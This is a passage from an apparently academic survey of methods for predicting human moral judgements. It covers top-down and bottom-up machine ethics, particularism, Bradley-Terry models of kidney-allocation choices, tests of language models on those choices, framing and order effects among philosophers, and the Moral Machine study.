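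The Andersons used this kind of rule partly because they had shown in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every way duties interact. But fixed weights do fit these six cases. If lane and harm each have a weight of 2 and the other duties a weight of 1, the preferred action gets the higher total every time. The two methods give different answers when the driver is only slightly over the limit. Suppose an ethicist scores taking control as one step better on speed and two steps worse on autonomy. The weighted total is then higher for leaving the driver in control, while GenEth's rule ranks the two actions equally, because each meets one of its conditions. If the ethicist scores the difference in speed as two steps, the weighted totals are equal and GenEth's rule ranks taking control higher. So even when two methods agree on all six cases, the answer in a seventh can depend on the form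 of the rule and on how somebody turns "slightly" into a number.

To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent), and on every question most of them gave the same answer as the system. They disagreed with it most about patients who refuse treatment.

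This result is weaker than it looks. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and agreement on those does not show that its rules work for new cases. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112 (85 per cent).

GenEth avoids the dispute between theories by relying on agreement about cases. The Andersons argue that ethicists often agree on what to do in the situations where autonomous machines are likely to work, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Like Rawls's requirement that considered judgements be stable, this restricts the method to settled cases. The restriction may be sensible for a car manufacturer, but it leaves a researcher with no way to use the method to learn how people will judge a disputed case.

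### Learning from verdicts alone

A pure bottom-up method does not use the list of duties. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch how it might work. Perhaps a thousand people would describe moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong. Each would then judge perhaps a hundred problems written by others, giving about 100,000 further verdicts. The researchers would train an algorithm on 90 per cent of the scenarios and test how well it predicts verdicts on the other 10 per cent. They would then revise the model and test it again on a completely new set.

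Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this learning "unsupervised" because the programmers supply no moral categories. Most computer scientists would call it supervised, since the algorithm learns from scenarios that people have labelled with verdicts.

Starting from examples takes a lot of data, because the algorithm has to learn from them even that promises matter and the choice between "a" and "the" does not. It may also give no reason that people would recognise when it predicts that they will call an act wrong, which is a serious drawback if a hospital has to explain a decision to a patient.

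### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that morality depends on general principles. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that a virtuous person's knowledge of how to act is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could write it down as a set of rules to apply mechanically. However careful the rules, following them would eventually be a clear mistake in some case. On his view, a kind person sees that a grieving friend wants company without deducing it from a rule. But judging without consulting a rule does not show that no rule exists. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) notes that a fluent speaker can also just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules.

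Jonathan Dancy has developed the most radical version of particularism. He argues that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example in which someone wipes the sweat from a man's brow. This is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it. But if the man is sweating because he is busy torturing a prisoner, Dancy holds that being considerate to him is no reason at all to wipe his brow, not even a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one.

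GenEth cannot represent a reason that counts for one action and against another. Each of its duties is to increase something or reduce it, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. If ethicists approved of comforting a patient but condemned comforting a torturer, the system would detect a contradiction, and the ethicists would have to add another feature, such as whether the person being comforted is harming somebody. Defenders of principles add similar conditions. They might say that a promise is a reason to act only if the promised act is not immoral and nobody forced the person to make the promise.

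Dancy objects that the absence of force only allows a promise to be a reason to keep it, and is not itself a reason. That distinction matters for explaining why an act is right, but a forecaster can ignore it and put the reason and its conditions into one formula. Rules can therefore handle reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as they change in regular ways, but such reasons cause trouble for any predictor that gives each feature a fixed weight.

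Particularism is also a claim about morality, and people may not judge as particularists think they should. For example, someone who applies "never break a promise" to every case may be making a moral mistake, but their judgements about promises are easy to predict.

### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with an ordinary example in which our judgement changes as we learn more facts. We hear that somebody broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge the act right. When we discover that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

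Jackson, Pettit and Smith base their argument on how we learn to use moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong and later applies the words to acts that nobody has discussed with her. Other speakers usually understand her, even when they disagree. If the acts people call wrong had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give her no guidance about the next case. Since she can apply the words to new cases, they conclude that the examples must contain a pattern that she has picked up.

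The view they reject is called the shapeless thesis. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), a limited defence of particularism, defines it as the claim that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have no natural feature in common. Acts of cruelty, for example, might have nothing in common except that they are cruel. McDowell's followers can answer that there is a pattern, but only people with the relevant moral concerns can see it. This answer does not explain how somebody acquires those concerns from a limited number of examples.

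Dancy's answer is more useful for thinking about algorithms. He compares a moral concept to the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and, said to a child found downstairs at midnight, "and what do you think you are doing?" He argues that these uses have no common core. Speakers know a range of uses and can recognise a new one when they meet it. A language model can also learn to use "and" from examples. If moral concepts work in the same way, an algorithm may be able to learn them even if no short principle sums them up.

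If the pattern argument is sound, a bottom-up predictor could succeed in principle, but the pattern might still be too long for a person to state. Philosophers on both sides accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so a complete list of possible acts and their moral status would contain no contradictions. Both sides also deny that such a list would be a moral principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail, and it would explain nothing.

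The argument also doesn't show that everybody learns the same pattern. The weighted total and GenEth's rule agree on six driving cases and differ on a seventh. Two children who hear the same examples could come to differ in the same way. Emotions and an understanding of other people's intentions help children learn, and an algorithm learning from text may lack these. The pattern in what a community calls wrong may also include the community's prejudices.

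### Guarini's network

Dancy had suggested that artificial neural networks might help to explain how people learn morality without principles. In 2006, Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, followed up this suggestion by training a small network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. The cases differed in the agent's motive, such as self-defence, and in the consequences. Guarini gave the network examples with verdicts but did not give it any moral principles.

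Guarini concluded that some moral cases can be classified without consulting explicit principles. He did not think this vindicated particularism, because people also revise their classifications. When they notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, they look for what distinguishes the cases and may change their minds about one. Guarini argued that principles best explain this kind of revision, which resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

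The experiment is weak evidence about human judgement. Its cases came from one small area of morality, and Guarini had already reduced them to a few facts about who did what, why and with what result. That removed the difficulty of describing the act, which was the first problem in Priya's case. A network can also follow a rule that nobody has written down, so a principle may describe what it learned even if its instructions contained none.

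### Mikhail's universal moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks that people make moral judgements using rules they are not conscious of. He modelled his theory of universal moral grammar on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers can tell that "the cat the sat" is not a sentence even if they cannot state the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that people judge unfamiliar moral cases in a similar way, using rules that are partly innate. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had already compared moral theory to the study of grammar.

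According to Mikhail, the mind first works out from the description of a case what caused what, which effects are good or bad, and which of them the agent intended as an end or a means. It then applies rules to this structured account of the act. One rule forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who has not consented. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad effect if the agent does not intend that effect as an end or a means, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available.

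These rules forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, because the push is a battery intended as a means, and permit pulling the lever, because the death is only a side effect. Most people give the same verdicts. In 2007 Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported that most people who judged two such cases differently could not adequately justify the difference, as one would expect if people apply the rules unconsciously.

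Mikhail's rules are explicit enough to program, so his theory resembles a top-down method. But he proposes them as an account of how people judge, so whether they are correct depends on evidence about people's verdicts.

Judgements that vary are harder for Mikhail to explain. Philosophers in the 2020 survey were less willing to pull the lever if they had answered the footbridge question first, although the act has the same structure in either order. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which includes slips and hesitations. Mikhail could treat the effect of order as a performance error, but he would then need an independent way to recognise such errors. Otherwise he could explain away any failed forecast. Someone predicting actual judgements has to forecast the errors too. Mikhail also has to explain why some philosophers would push the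 man. They might have different rules, or have the same rules and overrule them after reflection.

### Choosing a method while theories conflict

If the aim is to predict people's actual judgements, the disagreement between theories is a good reason to start from examples. The theories are still useful for choosing which features to record, because an algorithm that starts with a list of likely features needs fewer examples. This matters when verdicts are scarce, as they were for GenEth. The Duke group's proposal for kidney allocation and a later version of Delphi also combine the two approaches.

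Starting from examples has less of an advantage if the program is meant to give the correct answer rather than predict people's judgements. Somebody has to decide whose verdicts to treat as correct, and that choice can be as controversial as the choice of a principle. In a top-down program, the disputed assumption is at least explicit, so critics can find it. This approach also suits users who have already settled on a principle, for instance a hospital that has adopted written rules for allocating organs and wants to know what they imply.

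Idealised judgements are easier to predict when a researcher can see why the algorithm reached its output. If a model of Maria's judgements lists its features and weights, a researcher can see that her false belief about Ben's vaccination decided the verdict, correct it and run the model again. With a model that learned only from words, the researcher could also change the description of Ben, but might have to try many changes before finding the one that mattered.

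## Predicting one person's choices: the kidney allocation studies

Researchers need many verdicts from a person on cases of the same kind to learn how much weight that person gives to each feature of a case. Since 2016, the Duke group and its collaborators have collected such verdicts by asking participants which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions list a few facts about each patient, such as how many children depend on them and how long they have been waiting.

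The task leaves out much of what matters in a real hospital, including whether a donor's kidney is medically compatible with the patient. Most participants are members of the public, and no patient's life depends on their answers. But because every case has the same form, a researcher can give one person hundreds of them and compare the answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to analyse such choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive score, and the probability of choosing option A over option B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the probability of choosing A is 75 per cent.

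To predict choices between patients whom nobody has compared before, researchers calculate the scores from the patients' features. The model then has this form:

log odds of choosing A = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The odds are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds of zero mean that both choices are equally likely, and positive log odds mean that A is more likely. If the log odds are L, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−L).

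Suppose patient A has two more dependents than patient B, would gain 10 fewer years of life from the transplant, and had three more alcoholic drinks a day before falling ill. The table shows the forecast calculation for two judges, Nadia and Victor, with invented weights.

| Feature | A minus B | Nadia's weight | Nadia's total | Victor's weight | Victor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
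| Life-years gained | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Drinks per day | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Log odds of choosing A | | | −0.9 | | 0.8 |
| Probability of choosing A | | | 0.29 | | 0.69 |

Nadia will probably choose B and Victor will probably choose A. Although they disagree about the case, a model with the right weights for each person can predict that person's choice. A model with the average of their weights would give a probability of 0.49, which doesn't help predict what either will choose.

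Researchers don't know the weights in advance, so they collect a person's choices and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make those choices most probable. The weights are easy to interpret. One dependent counts as much as five life-years for Nadia and 16 for Victor. A researcher could tell Victor this and ask whether he endorses it.

The 0.29 can mean two things. Nadia's answers may vary, with her choosing A about 29 times if she faced the same comparison 100 times. Or she may always give the same answer, and the model's builder is unsure which. Asking her the same question again helps to tell these apart.

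### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, 2024) had done this, but with fewer than 50 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with a much larger group. OpenAI and Duke University paid for part of the work. Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author, discloses that he founded and owns the company Patient Preference Predictors.

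Participants could take part in up to five online sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The patients differed on eight features:

- number of child dependents
- years of life they would gain from the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- hours per week they could work after the transplant
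- years on the waiting list
- chance that their body would reject the kidney

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the features and the positions of the two patients each time, so that people would be less likely to recognise the comparisons. In two of the six, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In two others, two features favoured each patient. In one of these, the first patient was obese and had no children, while the second was of normal weight and had three children, but also had a drink a day and two violent crimes on record. In the remaining two, four features favoured each patient.

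Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed every attention check. The results cover only the 404 of these who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who keep coming back may be more conscientious than people who drop out, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

The researchers measured response stability by dividing the number of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a case by the number of times they saw it. (The paper's text describes this as the fraction of answers that deviate from the usual one, but its formula and stated range of 0.5 to 1 match the definition above.) Someone who sees a case ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8 and a response instability of 0.2.

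Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent and was lowest for the two cases with the fewest trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score 34 to 38 per cent, depending on the number of sessions, because random answers seldom split exactly in half. So on the hardest cases, participants were roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin. This much instability limits how accurately anyone could predict their individual answers.

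Keswani and colleagues also looked at which cases and which people had unstable answers. They estimated each person's weights from the comparisons that were not repeated, and used these to calculate how close the two patients in a repeated case were for that person. Answers were less stable when the patients were closer. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, since log odds near zero mean a probability near one half. Answers were also less stable for people who spread their weight over many features and, to a lesser extent, for people who took longer to answer. At least part of Nadia's 0.29 would therefore probably reflect real variation in her answers.

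### Whether the weights themselves change

Nadia's answers could vary from day to day while her weights stay the same. To test whether people's weights change, the researchers built a separate model from each session's answers. They checked how often two models of the same person agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for agreement by chance. Agreement was lower when more time had passed between the sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

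Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights. Two models of someone who had not changed would still disagree on some comparisons, and they would disagree more if that person's answers were erratic. This may explain part of the strong correlation (0.65) the researchers found between stable answers and stable models.

They split the participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups. "Unstable" here only means less stable than the typical participant.

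| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

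For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in weights so far. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a running total can only go up. The size of the total is better evidence that these people's weights changed. The 153 also answered faster than the 55 who were unstable only in their answers, which may mean they thought less carefully.

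### How well the models predicted

Keswani and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor. The first was a Bradley-Terry model in which a small neural network calculated each patient's score, so that features did not have to add up in a fixed way. The second was an ordinary neural network trained to output the choice directly. The researchers trained both of these on 80 per cent of one person's answers at a time and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. The third was GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which they trained further on half of everybody's pooled answers.

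The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people who were unstable on both measures than for the people who were stable on both. The ordinary network showed a similar gap. GPT-2's gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in all four groups. It had no information about whose answer it was predicting, so it could not adjust to people like Nadia and Victor, who weigh the same features differently.

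The researchers also trained the Bradley-Terry network on a single session and tested it on later ones. For training on the first session, a regression estimated the error immediately afterwards at about 14 per cent for people who were stable on both measures and 24 per cent for people who were unstable on both. Errors then grew as participants answered more comparisons. Among people who were unstable on both measures, this growth was statistically significant when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just missed significance when it was trained on the second (p = 0.06). Errors grew less in the other groups.

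Random slips would not make the model's error grow over time. If Nadia gave a careless answer one time in five, a model of her would be as inaccurate after two days as after a week. A growing error suggests that something about the person has changed, although the change could be increasing boredom with the task rather than a new view about who should get a kidney.

### Change of mind or noise

Suppose that on Monday Nadia considers all eight features of a case and chooses the patient with three children. A week later she sees the same case, looks only at the life-years and chooses the other patient. She may be tired and not reading carefully, or she may have worked out, after 200 comparisons, that life-years are what she cares about. Her recorded choices are the same either way, but Keswani and colleagues argue that an algorithm meant to reflect her values should ignore the change if she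 is tired and follow it if she has learned something.

People who keep using many features present a similar problem. They may not have settled views yet, in which case the researchers suggest showing them more cases before modelling their choices. Or they may believe that a decision about somebody's life deserves attention to every detail. The researchers could then keep the existing model and show these people where their answers conflict.

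Existing technical remedies work only if researchers know why people's answers changed. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people are learning but would make the problem worse if they are getting tired. Others treat unusual answers as noise, which works for lapses of attention but would discard a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

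If Nadia will be tired next Tuesday, a forecast of her actual answer that day should allow for her tiredness, whether or not that is a legitimate reason for her answer to change. Predicting her idealised judgement requires deciding which changes are legitimate. A researcher could show her both answers when she is rested and ask which she stands by, though she might change her mind again the following month.

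### What a weighted sum leaves out

A model can also go wrong because people don't combine features by adding them up. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Each participant discussed which features should matter, chose between patients in three comparisons and explained the choices. OpenAI also helped fund this study.

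Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum, by contrast, counts the difference between no dependents and two as much as the difference between three and five. Others took waiting time seriously only once it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

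The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought dependents should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. One participant looked at life-years first and considered dependents only if the life-years were close. A weighted sum cannot follow that rule exactly, because a big enough advantage in dependents would outweigh any difference in life-years.

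Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a factor mattered, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. In one of the harder comparisons, a participant chose a patient with a dependent over one who would live longer, then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A record of choices would include which patient this person picked, but not their unease about it.

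Some of these problems are easy to repair. A researcher can replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, or add a term that counts dependents only when the patient is young. But the repairs needed vary from person to person, and every extra term requires more answers from the person. A neural network can learn thresholds and interactions that nobody specified, although the resulting model is harder to explain to the person it describes. Neural networks still made many errors with unstable participants in the five-session study, so a more flexible formula would not solve the whole problem.

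Interviews are also limited as evidence of how people decide, because the reasons people give may not be the ones they acted on. In the five-session study, the participants with the most stable answers relied on few features but tended to report that more of them had mattered. The difference between groups was small and only borderline significant, but it suggests that people may describe their decisions as more complicated than they are. Many interviewees said that giving weights to features best matched how they had decided, yet they could not say what the weights were, which is a good reason to estimate the weights from choices.

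### Putting the weights into a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, both collected people's moral judgements and used them to adjust an algorithm. They first asked 100 people online to name features that a kidney allocation policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age was the most common suggestion (80 said it should be considered and 10 said it should not), though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) followed.

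The researchers then gave each of the three features two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers used these 8,092 choices to calculate Bradley-Terry scores in two ways, first with a separate score for each kind of patient and then with scores built from the three features.

| Patient | Separate score | Score from three features |
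|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

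"Cancer" means skin cancer in remission, and heavy drinkers had five drinks a day before diagnosis. To get the scores in the last column, start from 1 and multiply by 0.291 for cancer, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.089 for being 70. (The published table appears to have several of these scores in the wrong rows. The order here is the one in which they multiply correctly and match people's choices.)

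Three numbers reproduce the eight separate scores closely, so a weighted sum describes these choices well. This is consistent with the interviews, because every patient was either 30 or 70, and nobody can tell from such choices whether people apply a threshold at 50. The scores also pool everybody's answers, which hides differences between individuals.

A score of 1 against 0.236 means that a randomly chosen participant would prefer the first patient with a probability of about 0.81. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. If everyone very slightly preferred the first patient, everyone would choose that patient and the gap between the scores would be very large.

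The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney through swaps, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a willing donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the two can swap with the first pair, so the algorithm chooses the one with the higher score. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a higher-scoring patient, because the researchers had not asked survey participants whether one patient could matter more than two.

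Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62 per cent of patients found a match, with or without the scores to break ties. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for all eight kinds of patient, but with them the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the effect fell on pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

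When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the results hardly changed. An error in someone's estimated weights would therefore do little harm in this use as long as the ranking of patients stayed the same. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend their scores for a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any real priorities.

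### Language models on the same task

Instead of surveying people, a hospital might ask a general-purpose language model who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several such models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with those of participants in earlier kidney studies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may answer differently.

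When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They matched the majority less reliably on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependents, while most people chose those with more.

Larger differences appeared when features favoured different patients. For the eight kinds of patient from the 2020 study, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patient's health or drinking habits. People sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. In other cases that divide people, the models often chose the patient without a criminal record even when the other had more dependents or drank less. They also gave more weight than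 people did to life-years and working hours, and less to waiting time.

The models' answers varied much less than people's. In one set of 14 comparisons, about 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because each model answered many times while many people answered once. The five-session study found that one person answering repeatedly is also fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would put the same question to a single system repeatedly, so it matters whether its answers reflect the spread of views in the population.

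Hadi Hosseini's team also gave the models the option of tossing a coin. People used this option regularly, but the models rarely did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the models. According to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggested that people may avoid deciding because they do not want to be responsible for the outcome. If he is right, choosing a coin toss does not always mean that a person considers the patients equally deserving.

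Finally, Dickerson and colleagues tried to train four smaller language models to predict people's choices. They used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and dependents. They trained the models on 30 of each person's answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other ten. The table compares Qwen-3-14B, the language model that improved most, with two much simpler programs trained on the same data.

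| Predictor | Correct when people had to choose a patient (per cent) | Correct when people could also toss a coin (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before training | 58.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B after training | 76.7 | 65.8 |
| Small neural network | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | 77.6 | 64.4 |

Training improved Qwen's accuracy by about 19 percentage points on the two-way choice and 21 points when a coin toss was also an option. But a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did about as well. When a few numbers describe each case completely, a large language model seems to have no advantage over simpler methods.

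After training, the language models began to choose the coin toss, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than 75 per cent of the coin tosses that people chose. One likely reason is that the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting, and some people may choose a coin toss much more readily than others. In a separate test, the researchers showed language models a few of a person's earlier choices before asking for a prediction, but the models still did not infer that person's preferences.

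## Whose judgements to predict, and what to report when people disagree

A hospital that wants to know how people would allocate kidneys has to decide whom to ask. It could ask the public, who donate the organs, the patients, who live with the result, or the surgeons and ethicists, who know most about the problem. These groups may disagree. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving concluded that rules for unavoidable accidents must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, found that visitors to their website strongly preferred to spare the young. An algorithm that followed the commission's rule would predict those visitors' answers badly.

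The right group to ask depends on what the forecast is for. If a manufacturer wants to know whether people will tolerate its self-driving cars, it should ask the public. Awad and colleagues argue that even a rule that all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. Their argument is about public acceptance, and they add that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis of policy.

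It makes sense to ask the people who have to live with a decision. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that chooses which organisations receive donated food. The researchers surveyed a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and models of their choices predicted comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. But a food pantry's manager has an interest in the outcome, and Rawls excluded the judgements of anybody who stood to gain from the decision.

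Experts often know relevant facts that most survey participants do not. For example, a transplant surgeon knows what five more years on dialysis are like for a patient. Moral philosophers have a different kind of expertise, and their training might make their judgements more consistent.

### Whether philosophers' judgements are steadier

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by varying the order in which people read moral cases. In their first experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), order affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect.

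Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for the second experiment in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Everyone read the switch case and a case in which someone stops the runaway vehicle with another person's body, either by pushing him or by dropping him through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

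People rated pulling the lever 3.2 on average when they read the switch case first and 4.2 when they read it second. Since 4 meant "neither good nor bad", the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, people were more likely to give both acts the same rating if they read the switch case second.

| Respondents | Same rating, switch case first (per cent) | Same rating, switch case second (per cent) |
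|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the push case | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone who read the trapdoor case | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either case | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers, either case | 42 | 52 |

The specialists' shift looks larger than other philosophers', but there were only 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The experiment does not show that specialists are less steady, but it gives no sign that they are steadier. People in the reflection condition took about twice as long over the first case, but the order effect was no smaller among them. It was also no smaller among the 40 per cent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley cases.

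Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first such case they read, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description counted the people who would die, compared with 32 per cent when it counted the people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

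An order effect might be reasonable, because someone who has just condemned the push may notice a feature of the switch case they would otherwise have missed. It is harder to find a good reason for preferring a gamble when the description mentions deaths instead of survivors, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not rule one out. These comparisons are between different people, so they do not measure how often one philosopher would change her answer if she saw the same case again.

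Some kinds of wording may affect philosophers less than laypeople. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a test of five framing effects. In one case, a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers differed significantly depending on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, but moral philosophers' answers did not. The wording of a case like the disease problem still affected the philosophers, and across all five cases the difference between the two groups was not significant.

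Someone predicting ethicists' judgements should therefore not expect them to be steadier than other people's, and still has to allow for the effects of question order and wording.

### The Moral Machine data

In each scenario on the Moral Machine website, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses which of two groups of characters will live. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

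The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones, so visitors who had to choose between the two spared the young about three times in four. That could mean three quarters of people always spare the young, or that everybody does so three quarters of the time. Each session of 13 accidents included only two designed to test age, so we can tell little from one visitor's answers about which is true.

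Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for sparing the young was much weaker. The Southern cluster contains mainly Latin American countries and places with French influence. People there had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences tended to differ (a correlation of 0.49).

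Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the judgements of the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, so knowing these facts about a visitor would add little to a forecast. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. But two women of the same age and religion can still weigh lives as differently as Nadia and Victor weighed the facts about kidney patients.

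The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that these visitors may not represent their countries. Millions of answers reduce random error but cannot correct for missing the people who would never visit such a site. The cases are also artificial because the car identifies everybody correctly and everyone's fate is certain.

People's judgements may also depend on whose conduct they are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless somebody diverted it towards one. Each participant judged one of four versions of this scenario.

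| Whose act participants judged | Permissible (per cent) | Should do it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverting the train | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| A robot diverting the train | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| A robot, described as programmed by engineers, diverting the train | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9 | 65.3 |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's act by about 10 percentage points. Some of the other differences were not significant, and most people approved in every version. But a forecast of what people think a car should do may be wrong about what they think its engineers are allowed to program. Some participants also distinguished between what is permissible and what should happen. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 judged diverting the train impermissible but thought it should happen, and 43 judged it permissible but thought it should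 not.

### From individual models to one choice

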